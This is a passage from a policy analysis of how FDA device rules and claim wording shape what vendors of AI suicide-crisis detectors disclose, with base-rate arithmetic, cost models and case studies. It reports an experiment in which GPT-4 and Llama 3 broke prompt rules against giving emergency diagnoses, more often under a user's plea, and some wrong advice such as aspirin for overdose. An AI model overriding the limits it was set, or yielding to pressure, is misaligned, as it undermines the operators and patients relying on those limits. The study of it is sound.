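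Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations with chatbots from OpenAI and Google on five aspects of safety. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on the same kind of scale as MindGuard's 0.57, and the main AI judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. Four AI judges each caught between 77% and 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially harmful.

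The results also suggest that better detection won't fix some of the chatbots' worst mistakes. The clinicians found that a chatbot failed to recognise a risk in only 4 of their 270 ratings on detection. In a separate set of 270 ratings, they found 144 failures to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. A guardrail that flags the user but leaves the chatbot's next reply unchanged wouldn't prevent those failures.

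The vendor could support wording 1 by running VERA-MH on the same chatbot with and without its guardrail. But the clinicians found the simulated users' way of writing only "somewhat realistic", and in about two thirds of cases their judgment of how openly a user was meant to talk about suicide differed from the design. Bentley and colleagues warn against treating VERA-MH as a comprehensive certification, so a vendor or operator that advertised its product as "VERA-MH certified" would contradict the test's developers.

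### Why most flags would be wrong

Even good figures for sensitivity and specificity can mislead a buyer, because few users are at risk at any one time. Suppose that 100,000 people use a chatbot in a week and 150 of them are at risk of suicide. The crisis detector has the 90% sensitivity of wording 4 and a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flags 5% of the people who are not at risk.

- Of the 150 users at risk, it flags 135 and misses 15.
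- Of the other 99,850 users, it flags about 4,990.
- It flags about 5,130 people in total, and 135 of 5,130 is 2.6%.

If 0.15% of users are true cases, a vendor could truthfully advertise a detector as "95% accurate" because it is right about 95% of all users, even though fewer than 3 in 100 of its flags would be right. A detector that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of users.

The assumed rate is realistic for a large general chatbot. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the estimate in October 2025, which makes the rate 0.15%, or 150 in 100,000. The estimate leaves out anyone at risk who didn't mention it to ChatGPT.

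A larger share of flags are correct where more users are at risk, such as at a mental health clinic. The next table shows this for the worked example and for Verily's two sets of results. Nelson and colleagues calculated Verily's figures for the three higher rates, and the others follow from the same formula.

| Share at risk | Worked example | Verily's guardrail, its own messages | Verily's guardrail, NVIDIA's messages |
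|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 2.6% of flags correct | 15.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 38.3% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 26.9% | 71.6% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 48.6% | 86.7% | 26.8% |

Specificity matters most when the base rate is low. At a base rate of 0.15%, a detector with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9% for half of its flags to be right. None of the three tools reached that specificity on NVIDIA's messages.

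The vendor also has to measure errors per user, because a classifier's specificity can be lower per user than per message. Verily and Sword measured errors per message. In Sword's test, patients sent about 17 messages in each conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags 3.1% of safe messages and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 41% of safe conversations of that length at least once. The real figure is probably lower because the same people tend to be wrongly flagged repeatedly.

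A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. In the worked example, a flagged user is about 17 times more likely to be at risk than the average user. Showing a crisis line to 5,130 people to reach 135 who may need it takes little effort and does little harm. Having people spend five minutes reading each flagged conversation would take about 430 hours a week, the work of 11 full-time reviewers. Sending the police to 5,130 homes would do far more harm. Whether the detector is good enough depends on what the operator does with its flags, so the vendor should give buyers the figures they need to decide.

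If the vendor had sound evidence for both percentages, an accurate claim might read:

> In our test, the software flagged 90% of users whom clinicians judged to be at risk of suicide and 5% of other users. If 150 of every 100,000 of your users are at risk, fewer than 3 in 100 of the users it flags will be at risk, and it will miss about 15 of the 150. A trained person should review a flag before anyone contacts the user.

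A buyer learns much more from this than from "90% sensitivity." It also contains a clinical accuracy figure, so a vendor relying on the FDA's wellness policy couldn't use it.

### What wording 3 or 4 would need

Before testing wording 3, the vendor has to decide what "at risk" means. Vendors usually rely on a clinician's opinion of the text, but Nelson and colleagues note that clinicians detect crises only slightly better than chance, so a tool that agrees with them may share their mistakes.

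*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes how clinicians judge suicide risk by combining what a person says with their circumstances and history. Past attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs, but most AI systems have no access to that history. A person's risk can also rise and fall within one conversation. Even among people at high risk, few die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who put the number at three or four in every hundred over the next couple of years.

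Each way of checking the detector's answers supports a different claim.

| What the test compares the detector with | What the vendor could then claim |
|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels on messages | "Flags messages that trained reviewers consider signs of suicidal thoughts" |
| A structured interview with the user soon afterwards | "Identifies users at risk of suicide" (wording 3) |
| Attempts and deaths over the following months | "Predicts suicide attempts" |
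| What happens to similar users without the detector, in a randomised trial | "Reduces suicide attempts" |

The published tests of Verily's guardrail and MindGuard support only the first kind of claim, and only for simulated messages. To justify wording 3, a vendor would need to collect real conversations with the users' consent and have a clinician interview those users soon afterwards. The interview could follow the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions for grading suicide risk.

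To learn whom the detector missed, the researchers would have to interview some users it didn't flag. This is the expensive part, because in the worked example only about one in 6,300 unflagged users is at risk. The vendor could save a lot of money by running the study in clinics. To measure a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points, it would need about 140 people at risk. If 5% of a clinic's patients were at risk, it could find them among about 2,800 patients, compared with more than 90,000 users of a general chatbot. But the result would support a claim about clinic patients only, so the vendor couldn't use it to sell the detector to the general chatbot's operator.

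A study of later suicide attempts will make the detector look less accurate than it is if the operator acts on the flags and its help works, because fewer of the flagged users will then attempt suicide. Running the detector without acting on its flags would avoid this but would mean ignoring people in danger. Researchers could instead run it on old conversations from clinics whose records show what happened to each patient. That would be cheaper and safer, though the records will omit attempts that nobody reported.

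Wording 4 adds a 90% figure and an alert to a clinician, and both need evidence. The vendor should measure the figure at the threshold it ships, on conversations it didn't use to choose that threshold, and repeat the measurement whenever it retrains the classifier.

The alert may also lead a buyer to assume that patients will be safer, which a detection study can't show. The vendor would need to know how quickly clinicians respond, and whether they start to ignore the alerts once most prove false. The best test would be to randomly assign some clinics to receive the alerts and compare their patients' outcomes with those at the other clinics. Because attempts are rare, such a trial would need many thousands of patients. A small vendor could probably afford to measure only whether clinicians reached more of the patients who needed help, and in that case it should limit its claim to that result.

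## Whether the rules reward saying less

Wording 4, "Identifies users at risk of suicide with 90% sensitivity", would need expensive studies to support it, which the crisis detector's vendor can avoid by choosing wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies". A sensible vendor will therefore compare the revenue the stronger claim would bring in with its cost.

### The choice as an inequality

The vendor should make the specific claim only if

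R > C + D + L

- R is the extra profit that the claim would bring over the product's life, compared with selling under wording 1.
- C is the cost of getting through review, including the clinical study.
- D is the part of R that the vendor loses while it waits for permission to use the claim.
- L is the added liability, meaning the expected cost of lawsuits and insurance once the vendor has promised to find people at risk.

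Of these, only the FDA's fees are public. Its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists the rates in effect since 1 October 2026. A De Novo request, the likely route for a detector with no equivalent on the market, costs $191,020, or $47,755 for a small business. The FDA counts a company as small if its receipts or sales are $100 million or less, so almost any safety start-up qualifies. Registration costs $13,785 a year.

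The remaining figures in this example are assumptions. The detector has a five-year life, and the vendor sells it under wording 1 until it can use wording 4. Getting to wording 4 takes two years, one for the study and one for preparing the request and getting an answer. The study covers 2,800 clinic patients at $500 each, or $1.4 million. The quality system and the staff to run it cost $1 million. With the fees and three years of registration, C comes to about $2.5 million.

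| | Good detector, modest demand | Good detector, strong demand | Poor detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at risk whom it catches | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Extra profit a year from the claim | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $0.2 million |
| R (five years) | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | $1.0 million |
| C | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| D (two years) | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $0.4 million |
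| L | $0.3 million | $0.3 million | $0.6 million |
| R minus all costs | −$0.4 million | +$0.8 million | −$2.5 million |
| Best wording | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The good detector's vendor breaks even when the claim brings in about $930,000 a year. If the claim would bring in less, the vendor chooses wording 1. The poor detector's vendor chooses wording 1 at any plausible level of demand. When both vendors choose it, a chatbot company sees the same description for both products, although the poor detector misses four times as many suicidal users as the good one.

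Device law accounts for only part of these costs, because advertising rules would require the study anyway. Without device law, the good detector's vendor would pay for the study, lose one year instead of two, and still gain $1.5 million under modest demand, so it would publish its figure. The poor detector's vendor would lose $1.2 million by doing the same, so it wouldn't publish, and buyers could tell the two detectors apart. Device law adds about $1.9 million to the costs of the good detector's vendor, which is enough to stop it from publishing.

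FDA fees are only about 3% of the good vendor's review and liability costs, so a bigger fee discount for small companies would hardly matter. The study, the quality system and the delay matter much more. R is the hardest figure to estimate, but the state chatbot laws probably raise it, since operators now want a written promise that the detector works.

A vendor may also wait for a competitor to file a De Novo request first. A successful request creates a category that others can enter with a 510(k), for which a small business pays $7,163. The first vendor pays to find out what evidence the FDA wants, and later ones can follow its example.

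The inequality assumes that the vendor obeys the law. The vendor could instead use wording 4 without asking the FDA, which would replace C and D with the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of getting caught. If the FDA rarely acts, this may look better than either lawful option, especially to a vendor with a poor detector and little to lose.

### Why good sellers normally speak up

In an ordinary market, economists would expect the better vendor to publish its figure. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why in 1981 papers. They assumed that a seller can prove how good its product is, that it can stay silent but not lie, and that buyers know it has the information.

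Suppose five vendors sell detectors that catch 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of users at risk. If none of them publishes its rate, buyers assume the average of 70% and pay accordingly. The vendors at 80% and 90% then gain by publishing. Buyers can work out that the remaining three average 60%, so the vendor at 70% publishes too. That leaves an average of 55%, which gives the vendor at 60% a reason to publish. Only the vendor at 50% gains nothing by publishing, and buyers can infer its rate from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it always worked, no law would need to force sellers to disclose quality.

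Unravelling stops early when disclosure is expensive, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 for company managers who hold information that affects the share price. Suppose that each percentage point buyers add to their estimate of a tool's sensitivity is worth $100,000 to its vendor, and that publishing costs $1 million. The vendors at 90% and 80% still publish. The other three average 60%, so the vendor at 70% has no reason to publish, because it would gain only the $1 million it had to spend. If publishing costs $2.5 million, even the best vendor stays silent, because raising buyers' estimate from 70% to 90% is worth only $2 million.

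An operator then learns much less when a vendor gives no figure, because it can't tell whether the vendor has something to hide or is avoiding FDA regulation. The effect depends on the legal route, though. A vendor that relies on the wellness policy loses its protection by claiming clinical accuracy, while one that relies on the decision support exclusion has to show clinicians its evidence.

Regulation can also help make disclosures truthful and understandable, which the theory assumes they already are. Real sellers can lie or use a number that nobody can interpret, as the Texas settlement with Pieces over its hallucination rates suggests. Buyers may trust a figure more if the FDA has examined the study behind it, and that raises R. Review therefore makes disclosure both more expensive and more believable, which benefits vendors with enough customers to spread the cost but may not benefit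 smaller ones.

### The case for regulating promises

People act on what a company says its product will do. An operator that buys the detector under wording 4 may stop paying staff to read conversations, and a clinician may be reassured when no alert arrives. They have much less reason to do either with a reply filter sold under wording 1. It seems fair that a company that invites this reliance, and charges for it, should prove that the reliance is justified.

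The principle also keeps general-purpose tools out of device regulation. MedRegs' *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a post on the UK device regulator's blog, applies it to chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model is unlikely to be a device if its developer directs it only to general purposes and makes no medical claims, but likely to be one if a developer adapts or directs it to medical purposes. A rule based on capability instead would cover almost every general-purpose model, since all of them can discuss symptoms. The developer of a homework helper might then need clearance because students sometimes ask it about headaches.

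Regulators would also have to guess how people will use each product, because the same text classifier could screen patients, moderate a games forum or sort a bank's customer complaints. The seller knows which market it is aiming at, and its sales material usually makes that clear.

A specific promise is also easier to enforce. If a vendor advertises 90% sensitivity and its detector catches 60%, a regulator or customer can test the software and prove the claim false. Wording 1 would be hard to prove false, because "unsafe" has no fixed meaning. Avoiding medical claims also doesn't exempt a seller from other laws. Alexandra Sumner, a lawyer at a device company, explains in Bloomberg Government's *FDA Eases Wellness Device Regulation, But Marketing Is Still Key* (2026) that wellness products remain subject to advertising, product liability and privacy laws.

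Claim triggers may even help honest vendors by making their claims more credible. If anyone could use wording 4 at no cost, the vendor of the poor detector would use it too, and buyers would learn nothing from it. In the worked example, making the specific claim loses the poor vendor $2.5 million but the good one only $0.4 million. A buyer who sees a reviewed claim therefore has good reason to think the product works. This benefit depends on the FDA stopping vendors who make the claim without review, and on the cost being low enough that some good vendors still pay it.

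### The critics' case

Critics think the rules are wrong to focus on claims. In a December 2025 comment to the FDA, researchers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and two other universities described mental health chatbots as being in a "legal gray zone" (Stanford HAI, 2025). Some companies avoid regulation by calling their chatbots wellness products or by adding a disclaimer that the chatbots do not give medical advice. The researchers cite a representative survey of 2,000 American adults, 24% of whom had used language models for mental health. Many of them were presumably using products that nobody sells for that purpose, so a rule about claims can't protect them.

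In *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of European and American practice, arguing that a bot that behaves like a therapist should count as a medical product. They think the vague label is dangerous because it leaves a product that people use as therapy unchecked.

A small experiment supports the critics' claim that a label doesn't control what software does. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told GPT-4 and Llama 3 that they were decision support tools without FDA authorisation. The prompt set out the agency's criteria and forbade specific diagnoses or treatment orders, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked about a patient in each of five specialties, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as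 sepsis or an opioid overdose. They ran each request five times, which gave 25 emergency answers per model.

Both models followed the rules when asked about preventive care, at least in their final answers. In emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama 3's broke the rules by giving a specific diagnosis or treatment. When the user added a plea from a desperate intern, 20 of GPT-4's answers and 9 of Llama 3's did so. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, although their list shows Llama 3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin is not standard treatment for either.

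The models date from May 2024, and one prompt is a weaker safeguard than the filters and training a company could use now. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can sincerely say its product is not a device and be wrong about how it behaves. It doesn't settle what the law should do. If a product's behaviour decided its status, GPT-4 itself would be a device, a result that defenders of claim triggers want to avoid.

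Industry critics complain about the burden. Parks and Shick (2026), in *The TEMPO program and the future of digital mental health regulation*, write that many companies with new AI products for mental health sell them to consumers or businesses without openly calling them treatments. A claim such as helping users "maintain their behavioral coping skills" keeps a product within the FDA's enforcement discretion. Companies that want to claim more normally have to produce much stronger evidence. The only middle way Parks and Shick see is TEMPO, a new pilot in which the FDA lets selected companies sell before authorisation while they gather evidence from real use. Both work for firms in this industry, and their account is based on experience with clients, not a count of companies. Still, their description of the choice outside the pilot matches the inequality, in which a vendor gains nothing by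 proving slightly more than it has to.

Rules triggered by claims can also push people towards general tools that have fewer safeguards. Slingshot AI withdrew its wellbeing chatbot, Ash, from the United Kingdom in January 2026 because it was unclear whether Ash could count as a wellness product there. Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, asked former users where they had gone for support. A general-purpose AI tool was the main source for 27.1%, the largest share. Another 26% had found no support, 8.1% relied mostly on a private therapist and 4.9% on the National Health Service.

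There is reason to be cautious about these numbers. Only 393 of the 7,415 people the company invited responded, and they had used Ash much more than those who didn't. Four of the five researchers worked for Slingshot, which has an obvious interest in the result. There was also no comparison group, so some of these people might have used ChatGPT anyway. But the basic finding is plausible, and it challenges the view that a strict rule for purpose-built tools protects users while general tools stay exempt.

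The worst effect may be that a safety vendor chooses to learn less about its tool, as well as saying less than it knows. The FDA can count clinical testing as evidence of a medical purpose, so a vendor that plans to sell under wording 1 has both a legal and a financial reason not to run the study that would show how many suicidal users its tool misses.

### What sellers of other health products say

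Under a 1994 US law, a seller of dietary supplements may say, without FDA approval, how an ingredient affects the structure or function of the body, but it may not claim that the product treats a disease. The seller must have evidence for a structure or function claim, notify the FDA and print a disclaimer that the agency has not evaluated the statement. The FDA accepts "helps maintain cholesterol levels that are already within the normal range" but treats "lowers cholesterol" as a disease claim.

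A supplement maker with a good trial and one with hardly any evidence can therefore print the same sentence, as in the worked example. The comparison with AI safety tools is imperfect because shoppers can't test a capsule at home, while a chatbot company can run several detectors on its own old conversations and compare them, even if the vendors claim nothing. Large operators have the staff to do this, but a small wellness app probably doesn't and would have to rely on what vendors say.

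Sellers of mental health apps have often claimed too much. *Using science to sell apps* (Larsen, Huckvale and colleagues, 2019) examined the app store descriptions of 73 such apps. Nearly two thirds claimed the app was effective, for example at diagnosing a condition or improving symptoms or mood, but only one cited published research. The apps predate today's chatbots, but their sellers did the opposite of what the inequality predicts for a vendor that obeys the rules, most likely because few of them expected anyone to enforce those rules.

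Products that make stronger claims don't seem to be better, either. *AI Mental Health Apps* reports tests of five apps that Common Sense Media, a child safety nonprofit, ran with Stanford psychiatrists from January to April 2026. The testers had more than 3,100 exchanges with the apps, using accounts for children aged 8 to 15. They rated Wysa, a consumer app with more than 6 million users, an "unacceptable" risk, partly because a teenager could leave its suicide crisis pathway by denying the danger once. Sonar and Alongside, which schools provide, did best. Neither claims to be therapy, and with both, a person phoned the test account's guardian within 15 minutes of a simulated crisis.

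Two school products and one consumer app are too few to establish a pattern, and the human staff explain most of the difference. But the most clinical-sounding product was a poor choice, which is a reason not to treat modest wording as a sign of poor quality.

### Companies that tried to make the medical claim

Woebot was a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. It launched in 2017, and its maker retired it on 30 June 2025, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company had planned to seek FDA authorisation, and in 2021 the FDA gave its separate product for postpartum depression a "breakthrough" designation. STAT's Aguilar (2025) reports that the founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation, which she said had been a problem even before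 the company considered adding generative AI.

Her explanation may be incomplete, since founders rarely blame their own product. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* attributes the closure both to regulatory uncertainty and to a shift in demand towards generative chatbots, which made Woebot's scripted conversations look dated. The two causes are compatible, because if customers were leaving anyway, R was shrinking while C stayed the same.

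Kintsugi is a closer match for the crisis detector. Its software ran in the background of a telehealth call, analysed 20 seconds of the patient's speech and gave the clinician a signal of possible depression or anxiety. The company chose the specific claim and tested it against structured interviews by clinicians, but has since closed. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, its founder, Chang, announced that the company had spent $30 million and was giving its technology away. She blamed a distressed market, bad timing and bad luck, and didn't criticise the FDA.

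Accounts conflict on how far Kintsugi got with the FDA. Kintsugi's slides, on the FDA's website, refer to a pivotal study "in its FDA De Novo submission". *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), a blog post from the consultancy Innolitics, says that Kintsugi spent four years and $16 million on regulatory work and never got to file the De Novo request. Innolitics sells regulatory services, so it benefits from stories about companies that handled regulation badly. But if its figure is even roughly right, the $2.5 million in the worked example is much too low for a pioneer. At $16 million, the good detector's vendor would need more than $5 million a year in extra profit to break even.

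Not every closure is about regulation. Joe Braidwood shut down his therapy chatbot, Yara AI, because he concluded it was too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems, according to *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025).

Other companies made medical claims and won authorisation. Parks and Shick name three digital treatments, Rejoyn, Daylight and MamaLift, whose makers did so after running randomised trials against a sham treatment. Moen adds Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia, which the FDA cleared on 30 July 2026. Clearance can lead to billing codes that let clinicians charge insurers for using the product, a benefit companies cannot get by calling a product wellness.

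It is unclear how much the codes are worth. Parks and Shick themselves write that authorisation has so far brought "no commercial advantage", which suggests the codes have generated little money. The codes also cover only devices in a category for computerised behavioural therapy. A detector isn't therapy, so its vendor could benefit only by selling it as part of somebody else's cleared program.

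Authorised products remain rare in this field. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of the FDA's databases from 1996 to May 2026, found 26 relevant authorisations. Device makers in general are less put off. In fiscal year 2025 they submitted 4,151 510(k)s and 69 De Novo requests, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Small businesses made up 51% of 510(k) submitters and 81% of De Novo submitters, so many small companies evidently expect authorisation to be worthwhile. They mostly sell to hospitals and doctors, who may not be able to use an unauthorised product, whereas a chatbot company can buy an unregulated filter.

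### What is known about safety vendors

The evidence so far concerns chatbots, apps, pills and one voice tool, and there is less about companies that sell detectors. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) is the nearest thing to a survey. It analyses the websites of companies that monitor students online for schools to find out what they collect and how they respond to what they find. This analysis can't explain why a company prefers one wording to another.

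The evidence from individual products is mixed. Bark's software scans students' school accounts and alerts schools and parents to messages about self-harm, suicidal thoughts, bullying or violence. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a 2021 study that drew on the software, refers to "online safety tools" used in more than 2,600 school districts covering over 5 million children. This language is close to wording 2, "Flags conversations that mention self-harm for human review". Bark reached that scale by describing its product in terms of messages and safety. It may have avoided medical language because of the FDA, but schools may just prefer safety software, and Bark gave them its tools for free, so a stronger claim would not have brought in much money.

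Clarigent Health did the opposite with its Clairity app, which is unrelated to the breast cancer software of the same name. The app transcribed and analysed counselling sessions, and more than 80 schools around Cincinnati used it. *Clairity App*, a page from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital where the research began, describes it as "clinical decision support" that analyses speech for markers "calibrated to identify suicidal risk", which is effectively wording 3.

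The Cincinnati Enquirer's *Cincinnati schools are using an app to identify suicidal kids* found that none of the schools could vouch for the app's effectiveness. The developers' study had reported that the AI could find signs of poor mental health, but the newspaper found no independent evidence. A juvenile court that tried the app dropped it after two years because of technical problems. The Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website* (2025) reported that the company had apparently closed by early 2025, two months after the investigation. That report mentions no action by the FDA.

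If a vendor with weak evidence can use wording 3 in 80 schools while a careful vendor uses only wording 1, buyers may wrongly conclude that the first vendor has better evidence. The claim trigger works as a filter only if the FDA enforces it. One case can't show how often the FDA fails to do so, but it does show that underclaiming is a risk mainly for vendors that follow the rules.

Verily and Sword Health both published sensitivity figures for their classifiers, so device rules haven't stopped all vendors from disclosing performance. But the figures are for simulated messages, and neither company claims to know how many suicidal people its tool would miss. The reason may be legal caution, or just that neither has tested its tool on patients. Both are also large health companies with their own reasons to give away or publish research, so a small vendor might well disclose less.

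The idea that device rules make safety vendors underclaim is therefore mostly inferred from the costs and from neighbouring markets. A researcher could test it with archived websites. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on software that gives clinicians a single risk score. If vendors that sell to clinics began to advertise scores and accuracy figures after that date, and vendors that sell to chatbot companies didn't, the old rule had probably kept the first group from making those claims.

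## Proposed changes and what each would do to vendors' claims

Regulators, researchers and industry groups have suggested changes that would affect what the crisis detector's vendor can safely claim, though few of them had safety tools in mind. The changes would regulate software by what it does, bring some excluded software back under regulation, protect vendors that publish test results, or have someone other than the vendor do the testing. A good reform would give a vendor whose detector catches 90% of at-risk users a reason to publish that figure. It would also stop a vendor whose detector catches 60% from making it seem just as good.

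### Regulating what software does

Ostermann and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology want a bot that behaves like a therapist to count as a medical product. If regulators applied their reasoning to the crisis detector, it would be a device under all four wordings, because it scores people's messages for signs of suicide risk. Wording 1, "Blocks unsafe chatbot replies", would no longer keep the detector from being regulated as a device, so the vendor might as well use wording 4 and advertise the detector's sensitivity.

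Suppose each vendor earns $0.5 million a year under wording 1, and review costs and delays them as much as in the earlier worked example. If neither could sell during the two years before authorisation, the good vendor would make about $1.1 million over five years instead of $2.5 million. The poor vendor would lose about $1 million, so it would leave the market. Buyers would have no detectors for two years, and only reviewed ones after that. A good vendor that earns less than about $130,000 a year under wording 1 would also leave.

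The rule would burden makers of general-purpose filters most. A moderation model that sorts text into a dozen categories would become a device because one of them is self-harm. Its maker could seek review, or it could delete the category and sell a filter that doesn't flag suicidal users. The rule is meant to stop vendors from saying too little about their products, but it could also lead them to remove functions.

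*Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025), also from TU Dresden, describes a "Guardian Angel", an independent AI that would watch a user's conversations with a chatbot, warn of dangerous patterns and point to sources of help. Because this is close to a crisis detector, a rule based on function would probably also require it to be reviewed before anyone could use it.

### The FDA's two axes

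The FDA has not proposed such a rule, but its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 shows how the agency might compare software functions without relying on labels. The paper covers devices built on generative AI. That would include a detector that prompts a language model, as Verily's guardrail does, or one built into a therapy chatbot, but not a small classifier sold separately.

The FDA would rate each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on this axis, and the table adds a possible version of the detector for each.

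| What the function does | Medical example | Possible version of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a risk score for a future cardiovascular event | Gives a psychologist a weekly list of risk scores |
| Informs and directs action | Strongly urges someone to seek emergency care | Tells a clinician to phone a patient now |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Starts a set of clinical orders that a clinician oversees | Books a crisis appointment that a clinician confirms |
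| Acts autonomously | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Moves a patient from therapy to crisis care by itself |

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. According to Innolitics, the FDA places advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on this axis and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care high, though both only inform. All four versions of the detector would rank high, because a user they miss may die.

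Wording would matter less. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. It might rate a function as riskier if patients use it directly, since they are less able to spot mistakes. It would also count unnecessary escalation as a harm, so a detector couldn't do well just by flagging everyone. The vendor would have to report its false alarms along with its 90% sensitivity.

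### An exam and supervised practice

The position on the grid would help determine how much evidence the FDA expects. The agency is considering a "competency-based" assessment, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify, with one stage like an exam and another like supervised practice.

In the exam stage, which the FDA calls benchmarking, the maker runs the device through large sets of test cases. Innolitics lists ten elements, from clinical knowledge to performance across dialects and literacy levels. Emergency recognition is closest to the detector's job. Testers would measure how long the device takes to escalate as a conversation worsens, whether it reassures people too readily, and how often it escalates too little or too much.

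The stage like supervised practice, clinical confirmation, could take five forms, in rising order of rigour:

- running the device on past inputs from real patients;
- "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a clinic but does not affect care;
- conversations with actors who play patients;
- review of real cases by clinicians;
- a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

Many vendors could afford the cheaper forms of prospective study, and the FDA says not every device would need one. But shadow deployment is a poor fit for a suicide detector, because someone would have to read its flags in time to help.

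The assessment would cover the finished device, so the maker of a therapy program that includes the detector would report how well the whole program handles a crisis, and might never report the detector's own performance. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA also asks whether "supervisory agents" could monitor devices after launch, and how to evaluate those agents. A safety vendor could sell such an agent with a claim like "finds nine in ten of this chatbot's unsafe replies". That claim is about the chatbot, not a patient, and the buyer would want the figure for its dealings with the FDA.

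None of this establishes whether a vendor's tool is a device. Covington calls that a critical threshold issue for many developers and adds that the FDA has not explained how the grid relates to Classes I to III. Wilson Sonsini agrees that the grid does not establish device status, but thinks it hints at where the FDA may draw the limits of enforcement discretion. Crowell & Moring advises companies to reconsider if they have treated their generative AI tools as outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

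That advice seems sensible for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but the vendor of a reply filter has little reason to change its wording yet. The statute still defines a device by its intended use, so basing a tool's status on function alone would probably take an act of Congress. Formal policy could also be years away. Covington notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that key guidance took years longer.

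### What the comments asked for

The FDA took comments until 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500, with conflicting advice on how to regulate these devices. Two of the main positions concern how widely the grid should apply and who should be responsible for mistakes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts the two axes as a guide to risk management and evidence, but opposes using them to decide a device's class or route to market. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, wants the FDA to settle first whether each function is a device under the existing definition and exclusions. It also objects to treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. It objects to the word "competency" as well, and prefers tests of specific tasks.

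The Chamber warns that if a small difference in how a device is described changes its obligations sharply, manufacturers may design to suit the boundary rather than to address the risk. The crisis detector has this problem, since changing one sentence can cost its vendor $2.5 million. But the sharpest boundary is between devices and products that are not devices, and the Chamber wants to keep it. Its proposal would make obligations change more gradually for vendors that have already accepted regulation and do little for a vendor still choosing between wordings 1 and 3.

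*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Device makers would probably pass some of that responsibility to safety vendors by contract. The poor vendor would pay more than the good one because its detector misses four times as many people, so the change might help buyers a little. But the good vendor still misses one user in ten, so the change would also make a strong claim more expensive for it.

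Innolitics supports another of the paper's ideas, accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, because it argues that studies before launch can bankrupt a company and test only one frozen version of a product. The detector's vendor could start using wording 4 sooner, while independent clinicians checked samples of its real conversations. The samples would have to include conversations the detector did not flag. Otherwise the clinicians would see its false alarms but never the people it missed, and the poor detector would look almost as good as the good one.

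Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make this trade. FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept such data. She adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority.

### The power to bring excluded software back

Some critics of the FDA's decision support guidance would prefer the agency to use section 520(o)(3) of the Act, which lets the health secretary treat an excluded software function as a device again after finding that it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm. According to the statute's text on govinfo, the secretary publishes a proposed order with the evidence for the finding, allows at least 30 days for comment, and then issues a final order or withdraws the proposal.

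Four factors guide the finding:

- how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed;
- how far the software is meant to support a professional's judgment;
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its output;
- who will use it, and where.

The power covers the exclusions for electronic patient records, the display of medical data, and decision support, but not those for administrative or healthy-lifestyle software. The secretary does not seem to have issued an order since Congress created the power in 2016. The law firm Akin Gump's alert *The 21st Century Cures Medical Software Provisions* (2017) calls the process fairly cumbersome and warns that it might not allow a timely response. It also notes that the finding has to concern safety, not just whether the software works.

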